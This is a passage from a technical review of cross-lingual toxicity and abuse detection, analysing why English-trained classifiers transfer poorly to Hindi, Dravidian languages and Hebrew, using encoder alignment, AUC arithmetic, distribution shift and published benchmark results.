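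In language A, every first number is 3 lower than in English. A threshold of 2.5, which is perfect for English, would catch none of the toxic comments, but the classifier would still rank every toxic comment above every harmless one. In language B, toxic and harmless comments differ in the second number, which the classifier does not use, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. A classifier trained on labelled comments in language B would use the second number and make no mistakes. An encoder can therefore support excellent classifiers in two languages even when neither classifier works in the other language.

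Real comments form overlapping clouds. If the toxic and harmless clouds are round and equally wide, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$d$ is the distance between the centres of the clouds in standard deviations, $\theta$ is the angle between the direction the classifier uses and the direction that separates the clouds, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. With $d = 2.5$, the AUC is 0.96 at 0°, 0.81 at 60°, 0.62 at 80° and 0.50 at 90°. At the same distance, Malayalam's published AUC of 0.38 would correspond to an angle of about 100°.

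With 768 numbers per vector, the angle between two random directions is nearly always between 86° and 94°, which would give an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. If the languages were completely unaligned, their scores should therefore fall on both sides of 0.5. The published scores for the five Indian languages are all below 0.5, and only Hindi's is above 0.45. Real vectors don't spread evenly in all directions, so this range is only a rough guide, but misalignment explains an AUC near 0.5 much better than one of 0.38.

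### What makes languages line up?

Pretraining on several languages seems essential for this transfer. English-only BERT scores near zero at finding names in another script. Pires and colleagues checked whether its English vocabulary was to blame by training and testing it within a single foreign language. It then did about as well as an earlier leading system, so the vocabulary could represent the text. English BERT instead lacked a representation shared by English and the other language.

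Pires and colleagues suggested that pieces of text shared between languages, such as numbers, create a representation shared across those languages. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) tested this idea with "Fake-English", which is English Wikipedia with every character's code shifted by a large constant. Fake-English has the same words and grammar as English but no characters in common with any other language. Models pretrained with it still transferred to another language, and removing the shared pieces made very little difference.

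Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, extended this approach to English, French, Arabic and Hindi. They altered each language in one way at a time and pretrained a small model on the original and altered text together. They then fine-tuned the model on the original and tested it on the altered version. The table shows how many points lower the model scored, on average, than one fine-tuned on the altered language itself.

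| Change to the language | Sentence inference (XNLI) | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Word order of another real language | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Words in random order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Words in reverse order | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 |

Changing only the script of English, or only reversing its word order, lowered XNLI scores by 2 or 3 points, but doing both lowered them by 19. Pieces of text shared between languages seem to matter mainly when word order differs, perhaps because the model then has fewer other clues to which words correspond.

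All six languages use a different script from English, but Hebrew, like English, usually puts the verb between subject and object, while Hindi and the Dravidian languages normally put it last. What is learned from English should therefore transfer more easily to Hebrew. The losses from reversed text probably exaggerate the problem for the other five, since no real language exactly reverses English word order. When English was put into French word order, changing the script as well lowered scores by only another 1 to 6 points.

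Deshpande and colleagues also measured alignment directly. For each piece in the original vocabulary, they checked whether the closest vector in the altered vocabulary belonged to its counterpart. The share of correct matches had a rank correlation of 0.94 with success on XNLI. Alignment and XNLI success were both higher when the two languages' pretraining texts came from the same kind of source. mBERT has this advantage because all its pretraining text comes from Wikipedia.

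They suggest improving alignment deliberately, for instance with translated sentences, but newer work casts doubt on this. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) pretrained models with different proportions of translated sentences. Models trained without any translations reached similar levels of alignment. At most, the translations sped up alignment early in training and reduced the number of neurons specific to one language.

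Better alignment may also not be enough for transfer. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) examines alignment and transfer separately in 39 models pretrained on one or two languages, with tokenisers built for 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compares the weight changes that would improve alignment with those that would improve a task such as sentence classification. In most of its models, the two sets of changes are nearly unrelated, with a similarity close to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one training setup they conflict, with similarities from −0.42 to −0.64 for English paired with Japanese, Korean and Kazakh. This makes sense geometrically, because two languages can be aligned on most topics and still differ along the one direction that separates abuse from harmless text.

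### Transfer between the languages of MACD

MACD allows a direct test with abusive comments. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R separately on each of MACD's five languages and tested every version on all five. All the comments come from ShareChat, and all the annotators followed the same guidelines, so differences in platform or definition of abuse should matter much less than in most comparisons between languages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

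| Fine-tuned on | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.1 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 74.5 |
| Tamil | 58.8 | 87.9 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| Telugu | 61.6 | 67.8 | 89.5 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Kannada | 61.0 | 60.9 | 56.6 | 86.8 | 62.9 |
| Malayalam | 67.2 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 85.6 |

When trained and tested in the same language, XLM-R classifies 86 to 90% of the comments correctly. When trained on Hindi, it gets 70 to 74% right in the four Dravidian languages, although it had no labelled examples in them and each has its own script. Giving every comment the same answer would get at most 55% right, so a change of script and language family doesn't reduce performance to chance.

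A classifier trained on Hindi still scores 11 to 19 percentage points lower on a Dravidian language than one trained on that language. Some of this gap may come from differences in what people argue about or in how each language's annotators applied the guidelines, but imperfect transfer probably explains most of it.

Language family doesn't predict which languages transfer well to each other. Hindi is the best source for all four Dravidian languages, although it belongs to a different family, and Tamil is a poor source for its relative Telugu, at 55%. Hindi may have an advantage because MACD has slightly more labelled comments in Hindi than in most of the other languages, or because XLM-R's pretraining included more text in Hindi than in any Dravidian language.

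The Tamil version may also rank Telugu comments better than chance, despite its 55% accuracy. Its macro-F1 is 47.6%, and the calculation used earlier for MACD's translation test gives two possible explanations. Of the 3,194 abusive and 2,806 harmless Telugu comments, it may have labelled about 5,000 abusive, in which case it had learned little that applied to Telugu. Or it may have flagged only about 610, of which about 540 were abusive. In that case, its ranking is useful but its threshold is wrong, as with language A in the example above. AUC would show which explanation is correct, but Gupta and colleagues don't report it.

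The choice of encoder matters more when a classifier is tested in a language it wasn't trained on. When the training and test languages are the same, MuRIL and XLM-R both average 87%. Across the 20 pairs of different training and test languages, MuRIL averages 69.5% and XLM-R 64.8%. Trained on Tamil and tested on Telugu, MuRIL gets 69.6%, 15 points more than XLM-R. MuRIL's pretraining included translated documents and more Indian text, but this comparison can't show which of these helped. AbuseXLMR, a version of XLM-R that Gupta and colleagues pretrained further on ShareChat comments, does better still.

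An encoder's accuracy after fine-tuning on a language is a poor guide to how well it will transfer to that language from English. mBERT's high accuracy on MACD after fine-tuning shows that it can represent abuse in these languages, but not that it represents abuse the same way as in English.

### From English to Hindi

MACD has no English comments, so it can't show how much training on English helps. *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection* (2022) measures this for Hindi, combining three English datasets, with about 130,000 posts, and three years of Hindi posts from HASOC. The table shows macro-F1 on the Hindi posts.

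| Training data | mBERT | MuRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.768 | 0.799 |
| Marathi | 0.514 | 0.732 |
| English | 0.386 | 0.533 |
| English, tested on Hindi posts translated into English | 0.597 | 0.571 |

mBERT trained on English looks useless here. About 62% of the Hindi posts are harmless, so a program that calls every post harmless would have a macro-F1 of 0.381, almost the same as mBERT's 0.386. But mBERT may have flagged hardly any posts and still ranked them fairly well, so the score doesn't show that the ranking was at chance.

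Transfer from Hindi to English works much better than the reverse. MuRIL trained on Hindi scores 0.826 on English, not far below the 0.917 it reaches after training on English. Both directions start from the same encoder, so its alignment before fine-tuning can't be the only factor. The datasets and thresholds probably account for part of the gap between the two directions.

The paper concludes that transfer works best within a language family, which fits the Marathi result but not the MACD results. However, Marathi and Hindi also share a script, and the Dravidian posts in this study mix in English and often use Latin letters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language family. The paper also concludes that transferring a model works better than translating the posts, partly because translation introduces errors and can soften abuse. Google Translate, for example, turned a Bengali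 insult into "You're a puppy". With English as the source and Hindi as the target, however, translation did better for both encoders. Both translation scores are well above the 0.381 that a constant answer would score, so an English-trained classifier can detect some abuse in translated Hindi posts.

### From English to Hebrew

The most encouraging result is for Hebrew. *Offensive language detection in Hebrew* (Vanetik, Litvak and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned mBERT on 80% of 13,240 English tweets and tested it on about 1,040 Hebrew Facebook comments, about 40% of them offensive.

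| Training language | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 83.3% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 0.792 |
| English | 81.0% | 83.5% | 69.5% | 0.759 |
| Arabic | 41.2% | 44.9% | 89.5% | 0.598 |

The English-trained model correctly classified only about 24 fewer comments than the Hebrew-trained one, despite the change of language, script and website. CitizenLab's classifier has the same vocabulary as mBERT, so neither the Hebrew script nor the tokeniser makes transfer from English impossible.

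The Arabic-trained model did far worse, even though Arabic, unlike English, is related to Hebrew. It caught nine in ten offensive comments, but more than half of the comments it flagged were harmless. (Its reported accuracy may be a misprint, since the precision and recall imply about 50%.) Vanetik and colleagues had expected training on one language to help with related ones, but they rejected that idea as a general rule.

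English doesn't transfer equally well to every language. A model trained on the same English tweets detected only 9% of offensive Arabic tweets and was less accurate than labeling every tweet harmless. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain why Arabic did worse than Hebrew, since Arabic Wikipedia is larger. English to Hebrew is the only combination in the study that performs nearly as well as training in the target language, and that result would be more convincing if it were repeated on other data.

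Changing the source of the text can lower a classifier's accuracy more than changing the language. Even models trained on Hebrew Facebook comments correctly classified at most 60% of Hamad and colleagues' Hebrew tweets. Bell's low Hebrew score may therefore be due more to those tweets than to poor transfer from English.

### Detectors trained on English and Spanish

mBERT and XLM-R learned to align languages as a by-product of predicting hidden words. Sentence encoders such as Meta's SONAR have alignment as a main goal and are meant to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector, whatever the language.

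In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) used SONAR to build a toxicity detector at the Meta lab where most of Bell's group works. They collected short spoken utterances in 30 languages and had native speakers label them. The classifier is small, with about 600,000 weights, and takes SONAR's vectors as input. They trained one version on labelled examples only in English and Spanish, including about 22,000 English comments from Jigsaw, and another that added 1,200 to 1,500 labelled utterances in each of the other 28 languages. The AUCs below are for automatic transcripts of the test utterances.

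| Language | Toxic / all test utterances | Trained on English and Spanish | Trained on all 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 60 / 1,450 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 166 / 1,399 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 125 / 1,440 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 278 / 1,486 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The detector scores far above chance on both Hebrew and Hindi without labelled examples in either language. The Hebrew test set has only 60 toxic utterances, but the standard error at chance is 0.038, so the Hebrew AUC is almost seven standard errors above 0.5. A second, smaller test gave 0.72 for Hebrew and 0.77 for Hindi. The version trained on all 30 languages scores 0.75 on English, so the Hebrew and Hindi results are about as good as this kind of detector gets even with plenty of labels.

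Some of this success may come from how Costa-jussà and colleagues chose the utterances. For Hebrew and Hindi, they looked for sentences that contained a term from a toxicity list or whose English counterpart scored high on Detoxify's English classifier. The toxic examples may therefore over-represent the kinds of toxicity that English classifiers detect. The test also uses transcribed speech rather than written comments, and none of the 30 languages is Dravidian.

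A better encoder improves the results further. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) replaced SONAR with OmniSONAR, which covers about 1,600 languages, and used a subset of the same labelled data. Their final detector is OmniTOX.

| Encoder | Languages with labelled training data | AUC, all languages pooled | Average AUC per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR (MuTox) | 30 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
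| OmniSONAR | English and Spanish | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.839 | 0.854 |
| OmniSONAR, tuned classifier (OmniTOX) | 30 | 0.845 | 0.860 |

Changing only the encoder raises the pooled AUC by 0.052, about 90% of the total gain from MuTox to OmniTOX. Tuning the classifier adds only 0.006. With the better encoder, OmniSONAR, a classifier trained on labelled data in just English and Spanish does as well as one trained on all 30 languages with the old encoder. Adding labelled data in the other 28 languages still helps, raising the AUC with OmniSONAR by another 0.046.

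The pooled AUC is lower than the average for individual languages in every row. Pooling also compares toxic text in one language with harmless text in another, so it penalises a detector whose scores are generally higher in Hindi than in Hebrew. The gap is 0.028 in the English-and-Spanish version, about twice as large as in the other OmniSONAR versions. Labels in more languages therefore seem to help partly by making scores comparable across languages. A moderator could also correct for these differences by setting a separate threshold for each language.

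Scores also vary widely around the average, from 0.623 to 0.974 for individual languages in the English-and-Spanish version. Alastruey and colleagues warn that OmniSONAR's training didn't specifically preserve distinctions related to toxicity, and that nobody has checked the detector in the roughly 1,570 languages outside the test, which include all four Dravidian ones.

### Do easy tests overstate transfer?

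A classifier can score well by detecting something correlated with toxicity, such as topic or style. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) shows how much this can matter across languages. The paper studies harmful requests to chatbots rather than toxic comments, but its method is close to the one in the two-number example. Balani and Panda trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, for English requests, then applied it to translations into nine languages.

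The easy test compares harmful requests with ordinary instructions from another dataset. The two groups differ so much in style that classifying them by length alone gives an AUC of 0.69. The hard test uses XSTest, a dataset in which harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, resemble harmful ones. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.53 on this test.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
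|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Transfer looks almost perfect on the easy test, but on the hard one Telugu loses about 0.2 and Amharic falls close to chance, while Hindi loses much less. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the Telugu result. When Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals, Telugu did about as well as Vietnamese and Arabic, which lost less than 0.04 on the hard test. Fragmentation may contribute, since Telugu words split into the most pieces, but nine languages are too few to separate its effect from that of a shortage of pretraining text.

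The Telugu estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.90 for Qwen. The paper's description of which XSTest requests count as harmful is inconsistent, so its exact figures need checking. Even the lower end of the interval is well above 0.5, though. The hard test shows that transfer to Telugu is much weaker than the easy test suggests, but it doesn't show that transfer fails.

The toxicity results above are less exposed to this problem because most of the tests aren't easy. Many of MACD's harmless comments contain abusive words, yet the Hindi-trained model got 70 to 74% right in the Dravidian languages. MuTox's Hebrew test is hard for a similar reason. A word-list detector caught about half of the toxic Hebrew utterances, but only 4% of the utterances it flagged were toxic, so roughly 800 of the 1,450 test utterances must have contained a listed word. The SONAR-based detector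 still reached 0.76.

### How much of the failure is avoidable?

A detector can perform well above chance in Hebrew and Hindi without any labelled text in either language. MuTox's detector, trained on English and Spanish labels, reaches AUCs of 0.76 in Hebrew and 0.79 in Hindi. Bell's published AUCs are 0.44 and 0.46, or 0.56 and at least 0.54 if the labels were reversed. The test texts differ, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

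The evidence for the Dravidian languages is less direct. If the Hindi-trained XLM-R makes both kinds of error about equally often, its accuracy of 70 to 74% corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.77 to 0.82 under the formula for round clouds. CitizenLab's classifier would reach only 0.57 to 0.62 on the same languages, even with corrected labels. XLM-R can therefore carry much more information about abuse into these languages than CitizenLab's classifier does. But the Hindi-trained model learned from ShareChat comments labelled under the same guidelines, an advantage that an English-trained classifier would not have.

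Detoxify's multilingual classifier could help separate these explanations. It is public, uses XLM-R, and was trained on Jigsaw comments, with no labelled examples in any of the six languages. Someone could run it on MACD's original comments after checking the label codes. An AUC above 0.7 would suggest that CitizenLab's small encoder was the main weakness. An AUC below 0.6 would suggest that Jigsaw's labels are a poor guide to abuse on ShareChat, or that XLM-R doesn't align English abuse with abuse in these languages.

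## How do the test comments differ from the English training data?

CitizenLab's classifier was trained to recognise toxicity on comments from English Wikipedia. MACD's comments come from an Indian social network, and the Hebrew test uses tweets, mostly about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The classifier could therefore do badly on both even if its encoder handled the languages perfectly.

### Three kinds of shift

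Researchers call a difference between training and test data a distribution shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds. In the table, $x$ is a text, $y$ is its label, $p$ is a probability in the training data, and $q$ is the corresponding probability in the test data.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The texts: $q(x) \neq p(x)$ | The label a given text gets: $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ | The training comments argue about encyclopaedia articles, the test comments about film stars |
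| Label shift | The share of toxic texts: $q(y) \neq p(y)$ | What toxic and harmless texts look like: $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ | A tenth of the training comments are toxic, but half of the test comments |
| Concept shift | The label a given text gets: $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ | The texts: $q(x) = p(x)$ | One group of annotators accepts a remark about a woman's clothes, another calls it abusive |

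The names vary between papers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), for instance, uses "label shift" for what the table calls concept shift.

Label shift, a change in the share of toxic texts, doesn't by itself change the AUC, which measures how often a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) confirms this for six models. Their AUC stayed almost flat as the share of positive cases varied, with small fluctuations only when positives were extremely rare. Accuracy, however, depends on that share. Gupta and colleagues released a version of MACD with five harmless comments for every abusive one, which is closer to what moderators see. A program that labels every comment harmless would be right 83% of the time on this version. AbuseXLMR, their version of XLM-R, classified 93.1% of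 its Hindi comments correctly, compared with 88.0% in the balanced version, but its macro-F1 was lower, at 85.7% rather than 87.9%.

Covariate shift can lower the AUC, either because the test texts are unfamiliar or because more of them are borderline cases. Even a time gap between the training and test comments can lower performance. When Gupta and colleagues trained AbuseXLMR on MACD's older comments and tested it on the newest, accuracy was 5 points lower in Malayalam than with a random split, and at most 1.2 points lower in the other four languages.

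Concept shift can also lower the AUC. For example, a classifier might perfectly separate 100 comments that English annotators call toxic from 100 that they call harmless. Annotators following different rules might then label 80 of the first group and 20 of the second abusive. If the scores within each group are unrelated to the new labels, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.80. If the new annotators find abuse equally often in both groups, it falls to 0.50. To reach 0.42, the published score for Tamil, they would have to label 42 of the "toxic" comments and 58 of the "harmless" ones abusive. Different rules can therefore bring a score close to chance, but a score below chance requires annotators to find more abuse in the comments the classifier scores as harmless than in those it scores as toxic.

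### Wikipedia discussions and ShareChat replies

| | Jigsaw's first dataset | MACD |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Discussion pages of English Wikipedia | Replies to posts on ShareChat |
| Typical subjects | Edits, sources, deleted articles, blocked users | Films, religion, politics, other users' looks and habits |
| Average length | Roughly 400 characters | 85 characters |
| Share toxic | About 12% in Wulczyn and colleagues' data | 49% |
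| Annotators | Paid online workers | 53 trained annotators who moderate social media full-time |
| How researchers found enough abuse | Comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacks | Reported comments and a list of 15,000 trigger words |

The difference in the last row may matter most. The harmless comments in Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset are mostly ordinary discussion, while many of the harmless comments in MACD contain the same words as its abusive ones.

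Suppose a hypothetical detector gives one score to every comment that contains a strong word and a lower score to all others. If 80% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones contain such a word, its AUC is 0.88. If the toxic share stays at 80% but half of the harmless comments contain one, its AUC is 0.65, even though it detects the words just as well.

MACD's rules also cover more than insults. A comment counts as abusive if it contains profanity, a sexual reference or a threat, or if it attacks someone's gender, religion, political views or personal choices, such as how they dress or which language they use. Ridiculing people for supporting a party therefore counts as abuse. In what they call a crude first attempt, Gupta and colleagues sorted some of the abusive Hindi comments by type and found more attacks on personal beliefs and habits than profanity. The two sets of rules overlap, since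 Jigsaw's annotators would probably also call many of these comments rude or disrespectful, but such attacks may contain no swear words.

Even after training on MACD, XLM-R misclassified some difficult comments. It missed an abusive comment that contains no abusive word but asks why people blame Hindu festivals, and not animal sacrifices at Eid, for harming the environment. It also missed a Tamil comment that uses the number 9 as a slur for a eunuch. Besides the film line about dancing in front of "these dogs", it wrongly flagged as abusive another well-known line, in which a hero calls himself "bloody" and refuses to bow down, and an appeal not to turn an incident into a matter of Hindus against Muslims. Other comments are ambiguous, such as "Your figure is sexy", which could be a compliment or harassment. Gupta and colleagues accept that in such cases the model's label may be as good as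 the annotator's.

### How reliable are MACD's labels?

Two native speakers labelled each comment, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The speakers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 in Hindi, 0.72 in Tamil, 0.71 in Telugu, 0.70 in Kannada and 0.69 in Malayalam. If half the comments were abusive, a kappa of 0.7 means the two agreed on about 85% of them. XLM-R's accuracy of 86 to 90% after training on MACD is therefore about as high as the agreement between two people.

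Wrong labels lower the AUC by a predictable amount. If a balanced test set has a share $e$ of randomly wrong labels, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1 - 2e)(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If two annotators make independent mistakes and disagree on 15% of comments, each is wrong about 8% of the time. That error rate turns a true AUC of 0.80 into a measured 0.75. Random mistakes can't push the measured AUC of a good ranking below 0.5 unless more than half of the labels are wrong, as they would be if all of them were reversed.

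Gupta and colleagues' test on HASOC gives a rough idea of the combined effect of the comments' source and the labeling rules. XLM-R scored 76.6% after training only on MACD and 83.1% after training on HASOC itself, so changing the websites and annotators lowered its score by 6.5 percentage points. Jigsaw's rules may differ more from MACD's than HASOC's do.

### The Hebrew tweets

Hamad and colleagues collected tweets in December 2020 and January 2021 by searching Twitter for 55 Hebrew keywords. Most of the keywords related to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, such as "settler", "Gaza", "intifada" and "rockets". The search produced 15,881 unique tweets, which annotators sorted into five classes. An offensive tweet could belong to more than one class.

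| Class | Definition | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Criticises, attacks or degrades someone because of race, colour, religion, nationality or gender | 631 |
| Violent | Endorses physical harm to anyone, for any reason | 454 |
| Abusive | Insults someone in vulgar or street language | 124 |
| Pornographic | Promotes or invites sexual activity | 4 |
| Not offensive | None of the above | 14,681 |

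The abusive class is closest to what Jigsaw-trained classifiers detect well, but it makes up only about a tenth of the 1,200 offensive tweets. The test set has roughly 240 offensive tweets, so perhaps 25 of them contain a vulgar insult. A more typical tweet, which the annotators labelled both hateful and violent, demands deportations, house demolitions and life sentences without amnesty. A classifier that relies on swearing is unlikely to score it above a news report about the same events.

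The annotators were three Palestinian graduate students living in Haifa who speak both Arabic and Hebrew. Each labelled a different third of the tweets, so there is no measure of how often they agreed. A fourth bilingual speaker later reviewed 3,355 tweets and made only 73 changes to the offensive classes, but revising existing labels usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. Hamad and colleagues write that annotators should ideally be native Hebrew speakers who also know Palestinian and Israeli culture and politics, and that such people were hard to find.

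Even native speakers find it difficult to label offensive language. Liebeskind, Vanetik and Litvak (2024), in *From Linguistics to Practice*, asked two native speakers to label 450 Hebrew social media texts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.97 for threats but only 0.63 for whether a text was vulgar and 0.49 for whether the offence had a target. Some of the insults also depend on local knowledge. For example, Israelis often use the word for "leech" against a particular religious group, and a literal English translation loses that meaning.

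Hamad and colleagues also trained two Hebrew versions of BERT, HeBERT and AlephBERT, and tested them on their own tweet dataset and on an older set of Hebrew Facebook comments. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Trained on | Model | Facebook comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments | AlephBERT | 86% | 57% |
| Facebook comments | HeBERT | 79% | 60% |
| Tweets | AlephBERT | 69% | 68% |
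| Tweets | HeBERT | 64% | 63% |

When AlephBERT is trained on Facebook comments, it scores 29 points lower on tweets than on other Facebook comments, although the language, script and encoder stay the same. Its 57% on tweets is barely better than guessing, since labelling every tweet harmless would get about 52% right. A model trained on tweets seems to lose nothing when tested on Facebook comments, and Hamad and colleagues suggest that training on their data helps a model generalise better. But that model gets only 68% on tweets to begin with, and giving every Facebook comment the same label would already get 59% right.

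Adding Facebook comments to AlephBERT's training data lowered its accuracy on tweets from 68% to 63%, and adding tweets lowered its accuracy on Facebook comments from 86% to about 80%. More examples of the same task would normally help. Hamad and colleagues think it very likely that the annotators of the two datasets followed different guidelines, which would make this a case of concept shift.

### Swear words that signal no hate

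*Translate, then Detect* mentions slurs and taboos without equivalents in other languages as a reason to expect poor transfer, but doesn't measure their effect. Nozza (2021) measures it in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, using mBERT to detect hate speech against women in English, Italian and Spanish tweets.

Italians use *porca puttana*, literally "pig whore", as an all-purpose exclamation, as in a tweet asking how someone managed to break the washing machine. The expression appears in 276 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, and annotators labelled none of them as hateful. A model trained on English and Spanish classified all 276 as hateful. When tweets with a similar expression are included, that model classified 9 of 294 correctly, while a model trained on Italian classified 291 correctly. The problem is milder in Spanish, where a model trained on other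 languages was right 58% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on Spanish.

On Italian test data, mBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.449 when trained on English and 0.808 when trained on Italian. Removing the exclamations from the data raised the English-trained model's score to 0.662, so they account for much of the gap but not all of it. Training on English transferred better to detecting hate speech against immigrants, where these expressions matter less. In Italian, the English-trained model scored 0.590 on this task, against 0.777 for the Italian-trained one, and in Spanish, training on English worked as well as training on Spanish.

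Idioms like this could reverse a ranking if enough harmless texts contain words that the classifier scores as hateful. In the Italian data, the exclamation never signalled hate. MACD has similar cases, such as the film lines, but strong words there usually indicate abuse. Idioms may well make an English-trained classifier perform worse on MACD, but they are unlikely to explain scores below 0.5 in all five languages.

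### Functional tests in Hindi

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) uses short sentences written to show which kinds of text confuse a model. Some are hateful, and others look similar but are harmless, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Native speakers adapted the sentences to ten languages, including Hindi in Latin letters. The model tested was XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on tweets, fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech. Its macro-F1 was lowest in Hindi, at 58.1%, compared with 69.6% in Italian.

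In *HateCheckHIn*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) made a similar test in Devanagari and ran it on mBERT fine-tuned on Hindi posts from HASOC 2021. The table shows accuracy in percent. The sentences in the last column aren't translations of the others, so small differences between that column and the rest mean little.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | XLM-T, Italian | XLM-T, Hindi in Latin letters | Hindi-trained mBERT, Devanagari |
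|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 88.6 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 79.0 | 57.0 | 68.9 |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 81.4 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Harmless | 37.9 | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| "I don't hate" a group | Harmless | 33.6 | 10.0 | 19.6 |

XLM-T detects hateful sentences in Hindi almost as well as in Italian, although it was trained on no labelled Hindi. It does much worse on harmless sentences and flags most of those that praise a group as hateful. Röttger and colleagues suggest that transfer works better between related languages, and that people in India and Italy may direct hate at different groups. But they also point out that Mandarin had the best score, although it is related to none of the training languages.

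The last column shows that the Hindi-trained mBERT makes the same mistakes and flags even more of the sentences that praise a group. It seems to have learned that the name of a religious or social group usually means hate, which is a problem with the training data, not with transfer between languages.

### Does it help if the cultures are similar?

In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on hate speech in one language and tested it on Persian tweets. Each training set had 8,050 posts, half of them hateful. The F1 for Persian hate speech was 57% after training on English, 81% after Arabic and 86% after Indonesian. Persian and Arabic use similar scripts, but Indonesian uses Latin letters and is unrelated to Persian, so Bokaei and colleagues attribute the differences to culture. Hateful posts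 in Persian, Arabic and Indonesian often concern religion and politics, while the English ones more often target ethnic groups and sexual orientation. For vulgar language, which depends less on the target, training on English worked almost as well (77%) as training on Arabic (82%).

However, the size of the effect is doubtful. Training on Persian gave only 62%, and Indonesian posts are unlikely to be more useful than Persian ones for learning to detect Persian hate. The Persian-trained model had to distinguish hate from vulgarity and violence, which is harder than a yes-or-no decision. When Bokaei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a yes-or-no task instead, its F1 for hate rose from 54% to 72%. They report results for three kinds of toxic language after training on English, two after Arabic and one after Indonesian. If each model had to choose between that many categories, the English-trained one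 had the hardest task, which could explain part of its low score.

Shared targets could help explain why MACD's Hindi comments are such good training material for the Dravidian languages. People on ShareChat probably argue about many of the same politicians, films and religious disputes in all five languages, and few of these come up on English Wikipedia.

### Latin letters and mixed languages

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters or switch to English in the middle of a sentence. मुझे मानगो से नफरत है ("I hate mangoes") becomes *Mujhe mango se nafrat hai*. Spelling in Latin letters isn't standardised, so the same word can appear in several forms, and the tokeniser may split each one differently. Gupta and colleagues found that most ShareChat users switch between languages, so the researchers couldn't rely on the language in a user's profile.

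Das and colleagues tested how well detectors handle such text. They compared Jigsaw's Perspective with two mBERT models, one fine-tuned on HASOC and the other on a second Hindi dataset. All the sentences are hateful, and the table shows the percentage each detector flagged.

| How the sentence is written | mBERT (HASOC) | mBERT (second dataset) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.7 |
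| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 0.0 | 58.8 | 9.4 |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.4 |
| English in Devanagari | 12.6 | 1.1 | 23.7 |
| English, then Hindi in Devanagari | 49.3 | 46.7 | 66.0 |
| English, then Hindi in Latin letters | 5.0 | 65.0 | 46.3 |

The HASOC model flagged none of the 310 sentences in romanised Hindi, while the other mBERT model flagged 59% of them. Both have the same encoder and tokeniser, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data. The 59% may be misleading, because the test set has no harmless sentences in mixed or romanised form, and a model that flags Latin letters at random would also do well.

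Perspective's low figures may be out of date. Das and colleagues tested it in December 2021, the month Jigsaw introduced its newer model, and counted a sentence as flagged only if it scored above 50%. Lees and colleagues found that the newer model did very well on real comments in romanised Hindi, so a detector with suitable training data can handle such text.

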